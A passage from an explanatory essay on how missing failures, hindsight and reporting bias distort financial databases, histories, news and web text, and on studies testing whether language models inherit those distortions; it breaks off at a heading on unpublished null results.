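Missing failures can also make a strategy look worse than it is. Beaver, McNichols and Price (2007), in *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies*, studied strategies that rank companies by a figure in their accounts, buy those at one end of the ranking and bet against those at the other. Companies about to leave the exchange cluster at the bottom of these rankings. Betting against companies with low earnings makes money when they collapse, so adding the failures back to the data raised that strategy's return. Adding them back lowered the return of a strategy based on accruals, the part of earnings that a company hasn't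 yet received in cash.

CRSP still doesn't make this correction for its users. Schwarz and colleagues examined its new file format, the only one it has updated since January 2025, and found that it does not set missing final returns to −30% by default. Researchers have to know about the problem and add the assumption themselves.

### Histories written backwards

Hedge funds, private funds with few restrictions on how they invest, are harder to study because they choose whether to report. *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* (Liang, 2000) notes that studies using different databases have found different survivorship biases. Published estimates of roughly 2% to 3% a year are larger than most estimates for mutual funds.

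Voluntary reporting also creates backfill bias. Suppose four new funds trade privately for a year, and two gain 20% while two lose 10%. The two winners then join a database, which adds their first year to its history, while the losers stay out. The recorded average for that year is 20%, but the true average was 5%. All four funds may still be open, so looking for closed funds would not reveal the error.

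*The Worldwide Equity Premium* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2006) describes a British share index whose figures for 1919 to 1935 came from 30 shares picked from the largest companies of 1935, which nobody could have identified in 1919. The index showed an average equity premium (the return on shares above that on short-term government debt) of 10.6% a year, which fell to 5.2% after correction. Using a language model to test investments on old prices can introduce the same hindsight if the model's training data covers later events.

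### Stock markets that closed

Whole markets can also be missing from the data. Textbook estimates of stock returns drew mostly on the United States, whose market has traded through the past century with only short breaks. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share price indexes for 39 countries. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%.

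Their earlier working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), built a world index in several ways. The index returned 5.35% a year when it counted each market only since its last interruption, and 4.74% when it included defunct markets and assumed that they lost half their value when they failed. Over 75 years, a dollar would grow to about $50 at the first rate and $32 at the second. In the year before a break, prices fell by 27% in markets that disappeared for good and by 16% in markets that later reopened and recovered.

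Dimson and colleagues thought the worry about lost markets was overstated. Jorion and Goetzmann had early dividend records for only a handful of countries, and dividends make up much of what shareholders earn. Their newer data included dividends for 17 countries from 1900 to 2005. American stocks earned a premium of 5.5% a year over short-term government debt, compared with 4.2% for the rest of the world, and several countries did better than the United States.

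All 17 markets had survived, so Dimson and colleagues also worked out the most that the lost ones could matter. They estimated that the 17 made up 90% of the world's share value in 1900. In the worst case, the other 10% became worthless. The correct growth factor for the world is then the survivors' factor multiplied by

$$0.9^{1/106} \approx 0.999$$

which lowers the annual premium by about a tenth of a percentage point.

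The missing markets barely change the average return on a world portfolio, but they greatly change the estimated risk of holding one country's shares. In 1900, at least 33 of today's nations had stock exchanges. Shareholders in Russia and China later lost everything, or nearly everything. Based on the 17 survivors alone, the estimated chance of a national market being wiped out within the century is zero. Adding Russia and China raises it to about 11%.

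Missing years distorted the averages more than missing countries did. Dimson and colleagues compared their returns for 16 countries with the most widely cited earlier source for each. The earlier figures were higher by an average of 3% a year because researchers had used easily available data, which tended to be recent and to leave out wars and their aftermath. Dimson and colleagues still had to leave 1922–23 out of the German premium, because hyperinflation wiped out the value of government bonds and the formula divides by what is left of the safer investment.

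The remedy has been more archival research. The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025*, by the same researchers, covers 35 countries individually and includes 90 in its world index.

### Underestimating risk with a complete record

Investors who misremember what they expected can underestimate risk even when no fund, share or market is missing from the records. Volatility is roughly the typical size of a surprise. Suppose an investor expected a market to rise by 5% and it fell by 15%, a surprise of 20 points. Hindsight pulls the remembered forecast towards the outcome. With the weight of 0.6 used earlier for later accounts of events, the investor remembers expecting a fall of 7%, and the surprise shrinks to 8 points. A hindsight weight of $w$ multiplies every remembered surprise, and so the estimated volatility, by $1-w$.

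The student experiment described earlier, from *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* by Bruno Biais and Martin Weber, supports this idea. The results for students and bankers held up after accounting for differences in location, information, overconfidence and experience. According to the investment book *The Indomitable Investor*, the bankers who made the most money had the least hindsight bias. This is a correlation, and some other quality of good bankers could explain both their earnings and their low bias.

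### From databases to text

Missing failures overstated average returns by anywhere from a tenth of a percentage point or less to more than five points a year, depending on what was missing and over what period. For some strategies, and for the persistence of success, they led to understatement instead. These measurements therefore don't provide a standard discount for the optimism of written text.

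Statistical corrections were a poor substitute for the missing records. Carhart and colleagues tried a standard method, the Heckman correction, which models each fund's chance of survival and adjusts the results for it. They warned that it could give seriously wrong results if the survival model was wrong. If a vendor deletes every closed fund, the reporting ratio in the selection formula is infinite, and no reweighting of the survivors can recover the deleted funds. The reliable corrections came from old fund directories, over-the-counter prices and stock exchange archives.

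The comparison with text is limited because a database may drop a dead fund entirely, whereas newspapers can write about a collapse for years. Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, has had far more coverage than most energy companies that stayed in business. Someone who judged how common corporate fraud is by the volume of articles would probably overestimate it. But most dead funds are nothing like Enron. More than half of those listed by Carhart and colleagues merged into another fund, which might lead to a letter to shareholders and a line in a trade paper.

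Text also preserves some of the history of closed funds that a database of survivors omits. When a vendor deletes a closed fund, its good early years disappear along with its bad final ones. A newspaper archive still has the launch announcement and the admiring interview with the manager, but it may have nothing on the merger six years later, so the fund would appear to a reader to be still doing well.

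## History and psychology: how knowing the outcome changes the account

Most people who write about the past, including historians, reporters and encyclopedia editors, already know the outcome when they start. The admiring interview with a fund manager is an exception, because it dates from a time when nobody knew how the fund would end. Psychologists have spent half a century measuring how knowing the outcome changes people's judgement.

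### Estimates from people who know the ending

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. In it, the Gurkhas were few but brave and used to mountain fighting, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different one of four possible endings as true, so three of these groups read a false ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

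| Ending | Average estimate with no ending given | Average estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the British-Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave 24 comparisons between a group that had read an ending and a group that hadn't. In all 24, the ending seemed more likely to those who had read it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. In one version, students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

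Some of this shift could be sensible learning. If you draw two red and two blue balls from an urn of unknown contents, and then a fifth ball that is blue, it is reasonable to think blue more likely than you did before the fifth draw. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the shift was still 9.2 points. When students had to guess the answers of people who had never read an ending, the shift was 8.7 points. The students couldn't set the knowledge aside, or didn't notice that it had affected them.

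These numbers give a rough value for the hindsight weight $w$ in the earlier formula. The estimates for the four endings add up to 100%, so they average 25%, and the estimate for a reported ending could rise by 75 points at most. The 10.8-point rise is about 0.14 of that, so $w$ is about 0.14. With that weight, an event that deserved a 30% forecast looks like 40% if it happened and 26% if it didn't. This distortion is much milder than the one produced by the invented weight of 0.6.

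People's memories of their own predictions shift in the same direction. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, before the trips took place. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, 119 of the students tried to reproduce their estimates. Among those whose errors leaned one way or the other, about two thirds erred towards what they now believed had happened.

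Some events were real surprises when judged by the students' original forecasts. Of the events they had given no chance, one in ten happened, as far as they knew. Most of these surprises disappeared when the students recalled their forecasts, and very few events with a remembered chance below 30% had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which retold the experiment for intelligence analysts, added that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on this work, treats the failure to notice how much one had to learn as a form of overconfidence.

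The students' bias was stronger for things that happened than for things that didn't. When recalling their predictions, about three quarters of them overstated the chance they had given to events they thought had occurred, but only 57% understated the chance they had given to events they thought had not. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice a report that something failed to happen, and cite the historian E. H. Carr's remark that history mostly records what people did.

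### How large the bias is

Hindsight bias is modest when averaged over many experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. They estimated that at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, would decide differently because of it. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

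The two results are closer than they look, because a correlation of 0.17 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. If both groups' answers follow bell curves, Guilbault and colleagues' figure means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference. Both teams also found larger effects for almanac-style general-knowledge questions. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what historians write about.

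Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three. A 2021 study of 890 people found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Well over a hundred studies support the bias, so its existence is hardly in doubt, but there is little reason to expect its size to be constant.

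*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, describes a 1977 experiment in which the bias persisted even though the researcher had explained it to people and told them to avoid it. Attempts to reduce the bias also did not lead to smaller effects in the studies that Guilbault and colleagues pooled.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three parts: memory distortion, which is misremembering your own forecast ("I said it would happen"); inevitability, the belief that the event had to happen; and foreseeability, the belief that you knew it would happen. Memory distortion and foreseeability require someone who was there, so they will mostly appear in memoirs and interviews. Historians writing about the decisions of people long dead are most susceptible to the belief in inevitability.

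Inevitability also depends most on storytelling. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias is greater when the story is better. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Finding such explanations is a large part of historians' work, so the laboratory average may understate the bias in a well-made history book. The average may also overstate it, because the students had only half an hour, while a historian has years to look for evidence against the obvious story.

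### Historians on inevitability

Historians worried that knowing the outcome distorts accounts of the past before psychologists measured the effect. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticized historians who told English history as an advance towards the liberties of their own day. They divided historical figures into friends and enemies of progress, and credited Protestants with religious toleration. Butterfield thought that most early Protestants had not wanted toleration, and that it resulted from a long struggle that neither side won.

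Butterfield blamed abridgement for much of this. A scholar who spends years on a single decade keeps finding plans that came to nothing, while someone who has to fit four centuries into one volume keeps only what shaped later events. On this view, a history becomes more Whiggish as it gets shorter, so textbooks and encyclopedia entries would be especially prone to the problem.

Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney, who complained in 1912 that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Fischhoff also quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which found that the warning signals became easy to tell from the noise only after the attack.

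The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that even historians who never made a mistake would need hindsight. The sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows and records everything the moment it happens. The chronicler could report that Protestant nobles had thrown the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague, but not that a thirty years' war had started. Danto called such sentences narrative sentences, because they describe one event by referring to a later one. Without them, a history could do little more than record events as they happened.

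A narrative sentence can be true no matter how predictable the event was. The sentence about 1618 would be just as true if the war had been almost certain or a freak accident. Readers can't tell which from the sentence, and reading a thousand like it would teach them nothing about how uncertain the outcomes looked at the time.

One reply to Butterfield and Tawney is that historians have to use the outcome to select the facts that explain it. Millions of things were true of Bohemia in 1618, and only the outbreak of war there shows which few contributed to it. Selecting those few doesn't commit a historian to saying that they made war likely. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a medical parallel in 1959. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but most of them never develop it. The infection explains paresis when it occurs, even though a forecast of paresis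 based on the infection would usually be wrong.

Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) link explanation more closely to prediction, arguing in *Predicting the Past* that a strong interpretation should have some predictive force. If they are right, an account is weak when the causes it gives made the outcome only slightly more likely, so historians have a reason to make outcomes look probable.

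Scriven seems right that the historian makes no error of logic, but readers can still be misled. Someone who had read about syphilis only in case histories of paresis would badly overestimate the danger, even if every history was accurate. The restaurant articles were misleading in the same way, because they mentioned a side street mainly when the restaurant had closed.

### The case for might-have-beens

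An obvious remedy is to write about what could have happened instead. Niall Ferguson defended this in *Virtual History* (1997), with the rule that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time had considered and written down. The philosopher Martin Bunzl, whom Gill and colleagues cite, argues that historians rely on counterfactuals whether they mean to or not. For example, the claim that the alliances caused the First World War implies a claim about what would have happened in Europe without them. Psychological research also offers support, as Roese and Vohs report that asking people to think of other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. The average found by Guilbault and colleagues is less encouraging, but it covers many kinds of attempts to reduce the bias.

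There are serious objections to reasoning about what might have happened. Carr dismissed might-have-beens as a parlour game. Richard Evans argued in *Altered Pasts* (2014) that long chains of them add guesses to guesses and tend to reach conclusions that suit the author's politics. No one can check the answer either. Fischhoff notes that nobody could disprove an estimate of 7% or 98.6% for the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, and that the only estimate we can rule out is 100%.

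Imagining alternatives can also produce the opposite error. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked people how likely peace and war had been during the Cuban missile crisis. After thinking through the possible wars in detail, people judged them so likely that their estimates for war and peace added up to more than 100%. A history full of vivid near misses could therefore be as badly calibrated as one that presents results as inevitable.

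Gill and colleagues propose that historians make "retrodictions", in which they state what they expect closed archives to contain and how confident they are, then score themselves when the files open. British archives hold many government papers back for twenty years, so there is a steady supply of new files to test against. Gill and colleagues cite one historian's conclusion that friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt had in effect settled the matter of Britain's First World War debts to the United States by 1940. Later archival work showed that the debts went on causing friction for decades, and Britain has still not paid them. Enough scored retrodictions would show how well calibrated historians are, but the article only proposes the method and reports no scores.

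### Cables and encyclopedia articles

Researchers have compared some records from before an outcome with records from after it. In *Predicting History*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers scored the labels officials had attached to it, such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for the president or the secretary of state.

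The test year was 1979, with about 321,700 cables, of which the historians later chose 168. The best cut-off based on the officials' labels flagged 770 cables, including 17 of the 168. To approximate the ideal chronicler, the researchers also trained a statistical model on earlier years to learn what historians tend to choose. This model, which could use the subject matter of every cable, flagged 200, including 27 of the 168.

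The diplomats could partly tell which cables historians would later choose. A cable with high marks was about 40 times as likely as an average one to reach the published volumes, but for each flagged cable that the historians chose, there were 44 that they didn't. Some of the cables that both methods missed had looked like paperwork. One belonged to a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and filed as administrative, and it had the model's second-lowest score among the chosen cables.

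The comparison is less precise than the counts make it look, because the researchers decided which labels showed importance and how much each should count. Historians also had no need to print five cables about the same negotiation, so some of the model's false alarms may have been important cables that repeated others. Of its 173 false alarms, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was right in substance, but not that later importance is entirely unpredictable.

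Someone who read only the published volumes would find the 17 urgent cables and none of the other 753, and might naturally conclude that diplomats recognise historic moments as they happen. Leaving out the false alarms is enough to create this impression, even if no historian exaggerates anything.

Wikipedia allows a more direct test of hindsight bias in prose because it keeps every earlier version of its articles. In a 2018 study, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues compared versions from before and after many kinds of events. Most articles showed no sign of hindsight bias, but later versions of articles about disasters made the disasters look more foreseeable than earlier versions had. This fits the idea that the bias grows with the need for an explanation, since people are more likely to ask who should have foreseen a disaster than who should have foreseen an ordinary election result.

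A later paper from the same group, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019), reports less hindsight bias in Wikipedia than in individuals. Wikipedia's rules may be part of the reason, because editors have to rely on published sources, many of which date from before the outcome. Collective writing under rules can evidently limit a bias that almost nobody can suppress alone.

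A biased article that does get through can pass its bias on to readers. In *What drives increases in hindsight impressions after the reception of biased media*, Von Der Beck, Nestler and colleagues build on earlier findings that reading such articles increases readers' own hindsight bias. Readers who later write their own accounts could then repeat the bias.

News has fewer such rules. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators searched 50 English news articles on subjects such as Covid-19, migration and the war in Ukraine for wording likely to trigger various biases. They found 19 passages with hindsight wording, spread across 11 articles. They agreed fairly well on which articles contained it but poorly on the exact words. The articles came from a collection made for research on persuasion, so the share with hindsight wording, about one in five, is not an estimate for news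 in general. It does suggest that only a minority of articles use explicit hindsight, even among those written to persuade.

### Lost books and unreported deaths

Hindsight affects how people describe the events in surviving records. Other events are missing because the documents were lost or because nobody wrote them down.

Mike Kestemont, Folgert Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated the first kind of loss in *Forgotten Books*, for medieval tales of heroes and knights in six European languages. They borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have failed to see from how many they have seen only once or twice. If many tales survive in a single manuscript, then others probably came just as close to vanishing and did vanish. With $f_1$ works surviving in one manuscript and $f_2$ in exactly two, the number of lost works is at least about

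$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose that 100 tales survive, 40 of them in only one manuscript each and 20 in two. The estimated number of lost tales is then 40² / (2 × 20) = 40, so about 71% of the original 140 survive. For the real collection, Kestemont and colleagues estimated that about 68% of the works survive, but only about 9% of the manuscripts. Their estimate for works was around 81% for Irish and only 38% for English.

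A tale can survive the loss of most of its manuscripts, and popular tales had many copies. If each copy had an independent 9% chance of surviving, a tale with one copy would have a 9% chance of reaching us, and a tale with thirty copies a 94% chance. The surviving tales therefore over-represent what medieval readers liked. Anyone who used them to judge how often a new tale found an audience would overestimate, just as an investor who studied only the funds still open would overestimate how well funds do. If a tale's chance of survival had not depended on its popularity, the losses would have left us with less evidence but would not have caused this bias.

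Events that nobody recorded are harder to estimate, because they leave no single copies to count. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to estimate them by comparing news reports with court records, human rights files and military logs. One study found that international news covered 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008. In Iraq, journalists tended to miss small incidents but were more likely than the military to report incidents involving civilians. During the Libyan revolution, newspapers in non-democracies ignored the government's atrocities and over-reported the rebels', while newspapers in democracies did the reverse.

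Gaps like these distort frequencies. If reporters cover most of the attacks that kill fifty people and few of those that kill one, their archive undercounts attacks and makes the typical one look deadlier than it is. The formula for the reporting ratio describes this case, and it also describes the lost manuscripts if we replace the chance of coverage with the chance of survival.

Retelling events after the outcome is known distorts how predictable that outcome seems without changing the number of cases recorded, as in the archive where every closed restaurant had its article. The State Department cables show that omissions can also distort predictability, when a record drops the alarms that came to nothing and keeps the ones that historians later found important.

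Correcting for hindsight requires forecasts made before the event, and few events have them. The cables and old versions of Wikipedia articles are partial substitutes. So is the dated text that some researchers now use to train time-bounded models, which learn only from writing older than a chosen date.

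## What texts leave out and what language models learn from it

Even text from before an outcome is a poor guide to how often things happen, because writers in every period leave out what their readers already know. Few people write in a diary that they breathed all day or that the train came on time. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured this effect in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, while "was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times.

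Their explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue because the listener would otherwise imagine a yellow one. They also write about what matters to them. Reports of a forest fire include the number of people and houses lost but not the number of chipmunks, and people don't mention a scratch on someone's left arm, however unusual it is.

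Crashes show how much text can differ from the world. Gordon and Van Durme compared the word counts with American travel statistics for 2006. The last column here is the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 388,000 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,000 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
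| Plane | 79,747,000 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions. Plane crashes got about 2,700 times as many mentions per crash as motorcycle crashes. The last column is only a rough guide, because web text also covers other countries and earlier years. A single plane crash can also kill hundreds of people, so some of the extra attention is reasonable.

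### Too many winners and too many victims

The same web text also overrepresents success. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, so if these phrases are typical, wins are reported at least six times as often as losses, relative to how often each happens. Some losers no doubt wrote that they "came third", but even phrases for taking part, such as "entered the race", appeared only 22,512 times. Gordon and Van Durme also repeat a story from Douglas Lenat about Cyc, a large database of common knowledge that his team built by hand. At one point, Cyc inferred that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because the database contained only famous people from that time.

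News and fiction over-represent dramatic deaths. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes an earlier study that compared the deaths reported over six months in two American newspapers from 1975 with real death statistics. The newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares a fan-made catalogue of film deaths with the ten leading causes of death in the United States in 2021. Films greatly over-represented suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents.

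A model that learned all of this could overestimate a runner's chances and underestimate a passenger's, so a single correction for optimism would not fix both forecasts.

### Early models copied the bias

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the score for each verb with estimates, mostly from American statistics, of how often each action or event occurs in a person's lifetime.

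They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. Google's raw word counts had a divergence of 2.94 from the real frequencies. RoBERTa's was 3.08, and BERT's and GPT-2's were both 3.77, so all three models were less accurate than the word counts. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but worse on breathing and thinking. They also overestimated the frequency of dying even more than the counts did.

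BERT's four highest-scoring endings for "The person ___" were "wins", "died", "dies" and "won", which together accounted for 41% of the score. "Wins" and "won" had four times the score of "lost" and "loses", a skew toward winning similar to the one in the race counts.

One weakness of the test is that a model's score for a word measures how well the word fits the sentence. Hardly anyone writes "The person is breathing" unless there is some doubt about it. A model could therefore correctly represent that people breathe all the time and still fail the test. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies, but note that researchers often use them as a proxy for plausibility.

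Gordon and Van Durme suggested recovering ordinary facts from text by looking for mentions of surprises. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Shwartz and Choi tried this by having models score sentences of the form "this happened, yet surprisingly that did not". This usually made the models worse at picking the more likely of two outcomes, because they gave too little weight to the word "not". For example, a model wrongly rated as plausible a sentence saying that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water.

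### The colour of a banana

Colour makes a cleaner test, because people largely agree on what colour a carrot is. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers were least likely to give a colour when it was obvious, which is consistent with reporting bias. In the book counts, a colour word came before the names of objects with one typical colour 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as cars.

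The models did no better than the counts. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that books mention most often was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for RoBERTa, 40% for GPT-2 and 34% for ALBERT. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did not do better. They also found a misleading count in Wikipedia, where the colour most often attached to penguins is blue because one species is called the blue penguin.

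All these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Also in 2022, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the colour test to GPT-3 and PaLM, whose largest versions were more than a hundred times that size. They asked each question on its own and after five worked examples.

| Correct colour, objects with one typical colour | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
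|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent colour in books | – | 44% | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 71% | 82% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 53% | 81% |

The largest models gave the right colour far more often than the word counts did. With five examples, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's ratings across all 521 objects rose from 0.53 in the smallest version to 0.66 in the largest. The correlation between PaLM's answers and the word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60, so the improvement did not come from matching the counts more closely.

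A model that generalises therefore won't necessarily reproduce a bias in word counts. Text contains indirect evidence of a banana's colour, such as remarks that a green one isn't ripe yet. Liu and colleagues counted only colours that came directly before the object, and they note that a large model may instead have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour outright. In either case, the text contained the right answer, directly or indirectly, which may not be true for a success rate.

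The examples in the prompt mattered nearly as much as model size. Adding five examples raised the largest PaLM from 53% to 81%. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of 198 other objects, so it had already learned much of what it needed but didn't use it when given the question alone.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Models were weaker on events that could go either way, which are mostly what forecasts are about. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five base models on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

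In one set of pairs, the less plausible sentence was usually impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". The models chose correctly 93% to 98% of the time, and people's average ratings were right every time. In another set, the less plausible sentence was usually just unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". Here the models scored 74% to 84%, compared with 95% for people. Scores on the second set rose with model size, but even the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of people. Kauf and colleagues list reporting bias among the obstacles, but the experiment did not isolate it from other causes.

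Later work found that even the first result was fragile. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models on sentences chosen to mislead them. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket either from an explorer, which is odd but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible but fits the topic of cars better. Every model gave the impossible version a higher probability in at least half of these pairs. In a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised accuracy above chance. *Shades of Zero* (2025) used sentences that were not designed to mislead and found that model probabilities broadly matched people's ratings of how likely events were.

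The failure may lie more in the word probabilities than in what the network has learned. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the internal numbers that models compute while reading a sentence. They took matched pairs, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire, subtracted the numbers for the impossible event from those for the probable one, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average is a direction inside the network from impossible to probable. They then checked which sentence of a new pair lay further along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method sorted events at least as well as sentence probabilities did, even on misleading pairs from the same source as the English pairs that Michaelov and colleagues used.

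Testing a model only by its word probabilities may also make it look worse than asking it directly would, as happened with the survey questions described earlier. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model some statistics on illness among hospital staff. When they asked a multiple-choice question about one worker's chance of anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, which was 11%. In a dialogue based on the same figures, it named anxiety as the most likely condition, then calculated that burnout was more likely, at 14.6% compared with 10.5% for anxiety.

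### Where size did not help

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of reporting bias, concerns models that process images as well as text. People caption a photo "at the game today!" and don't mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. The study estimates that in a collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1% say what an image does not show and about 0.1% describe where things are in relation to each other, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

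Models that learned from these captions did badly on what the captions omit. When choosing the true caption of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown" from four options, they were right 12% to 13% of the time, about half the rate of guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". Across 32 models of different sizes and amounts of training, scale improved counting slowly and the other skills little or not at all. Commercial models did better, with OpenAI's o1 reaching 65% on negation and 97% or more on position and time, but outside researchers can't determine why because the training data are secret.

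This seems to contradict the colour results, and Kamath and colleagues suggest why. A model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to a horse because the colour looks similar on both, but a photo taken before a game has little in common with one taken before an exam. If that is right, models will overcome reporting bias where knowledge carries over from well-covered cases to neglected ones. Success rates may carry over poorly, since the survival rate of restaurants is weak evidence about home-built boats.

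Kamath and colleagues also changed the text and measured the effect, which few studies in this area have done. When they asked caption writers to mention what was absent, the share of captions with a negation rose from 2% to 52%. They then trained one model further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data, 7% of which involved counting, raised the score to 50.7%. The difference is about 19 of the 507 test images, and the test measured a skill rather than the model's probabilities, so the result is only modest support for the idea that gaps in text distort those probabilities.

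### Real frequencies and causes of death

The closest recent test of real frequencies is by Plečko and colleagues. The newest models they tested were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025. Models did best on who gets arrested for which crimes, on census questions, and on who holds which degrees and jobs. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web on eleven tasks where it had scored zero, it scored zero again on all of them. They did not record how often people write about each subject, so the results can't show whether the models' errors follow the slant of written records.

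Causes of death would make a better test, because official tables give the true numbers and researchers already know roughly how newspapers distort them. No published study seems to have asked language models for these numbers and compared the errors with news coverage. No one seems to have repeated the action or colour tests on the leading models of 2026 either. These models may simply recall the official tables, which are easy to find online. If they instead underestimate deaths from disease and overestimate murders, matching the slant of newspaper coverage in 1975, that would be much more direct evidence that a bias in the record had passed into a model's estimates.

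## The scientific literature: few null results and what models predict

Scientists choose which studies to write up, but some records of their work don't depend on how a study turned out. Researchers list many studies in a public registry before they have any results, often with a plan for the analysis (a preregistration). Some journals also offer registered reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the paper whatever the researchers find. Comparing these records with ordinary papers shows what usually goes unpublished.

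### How many null results are missing

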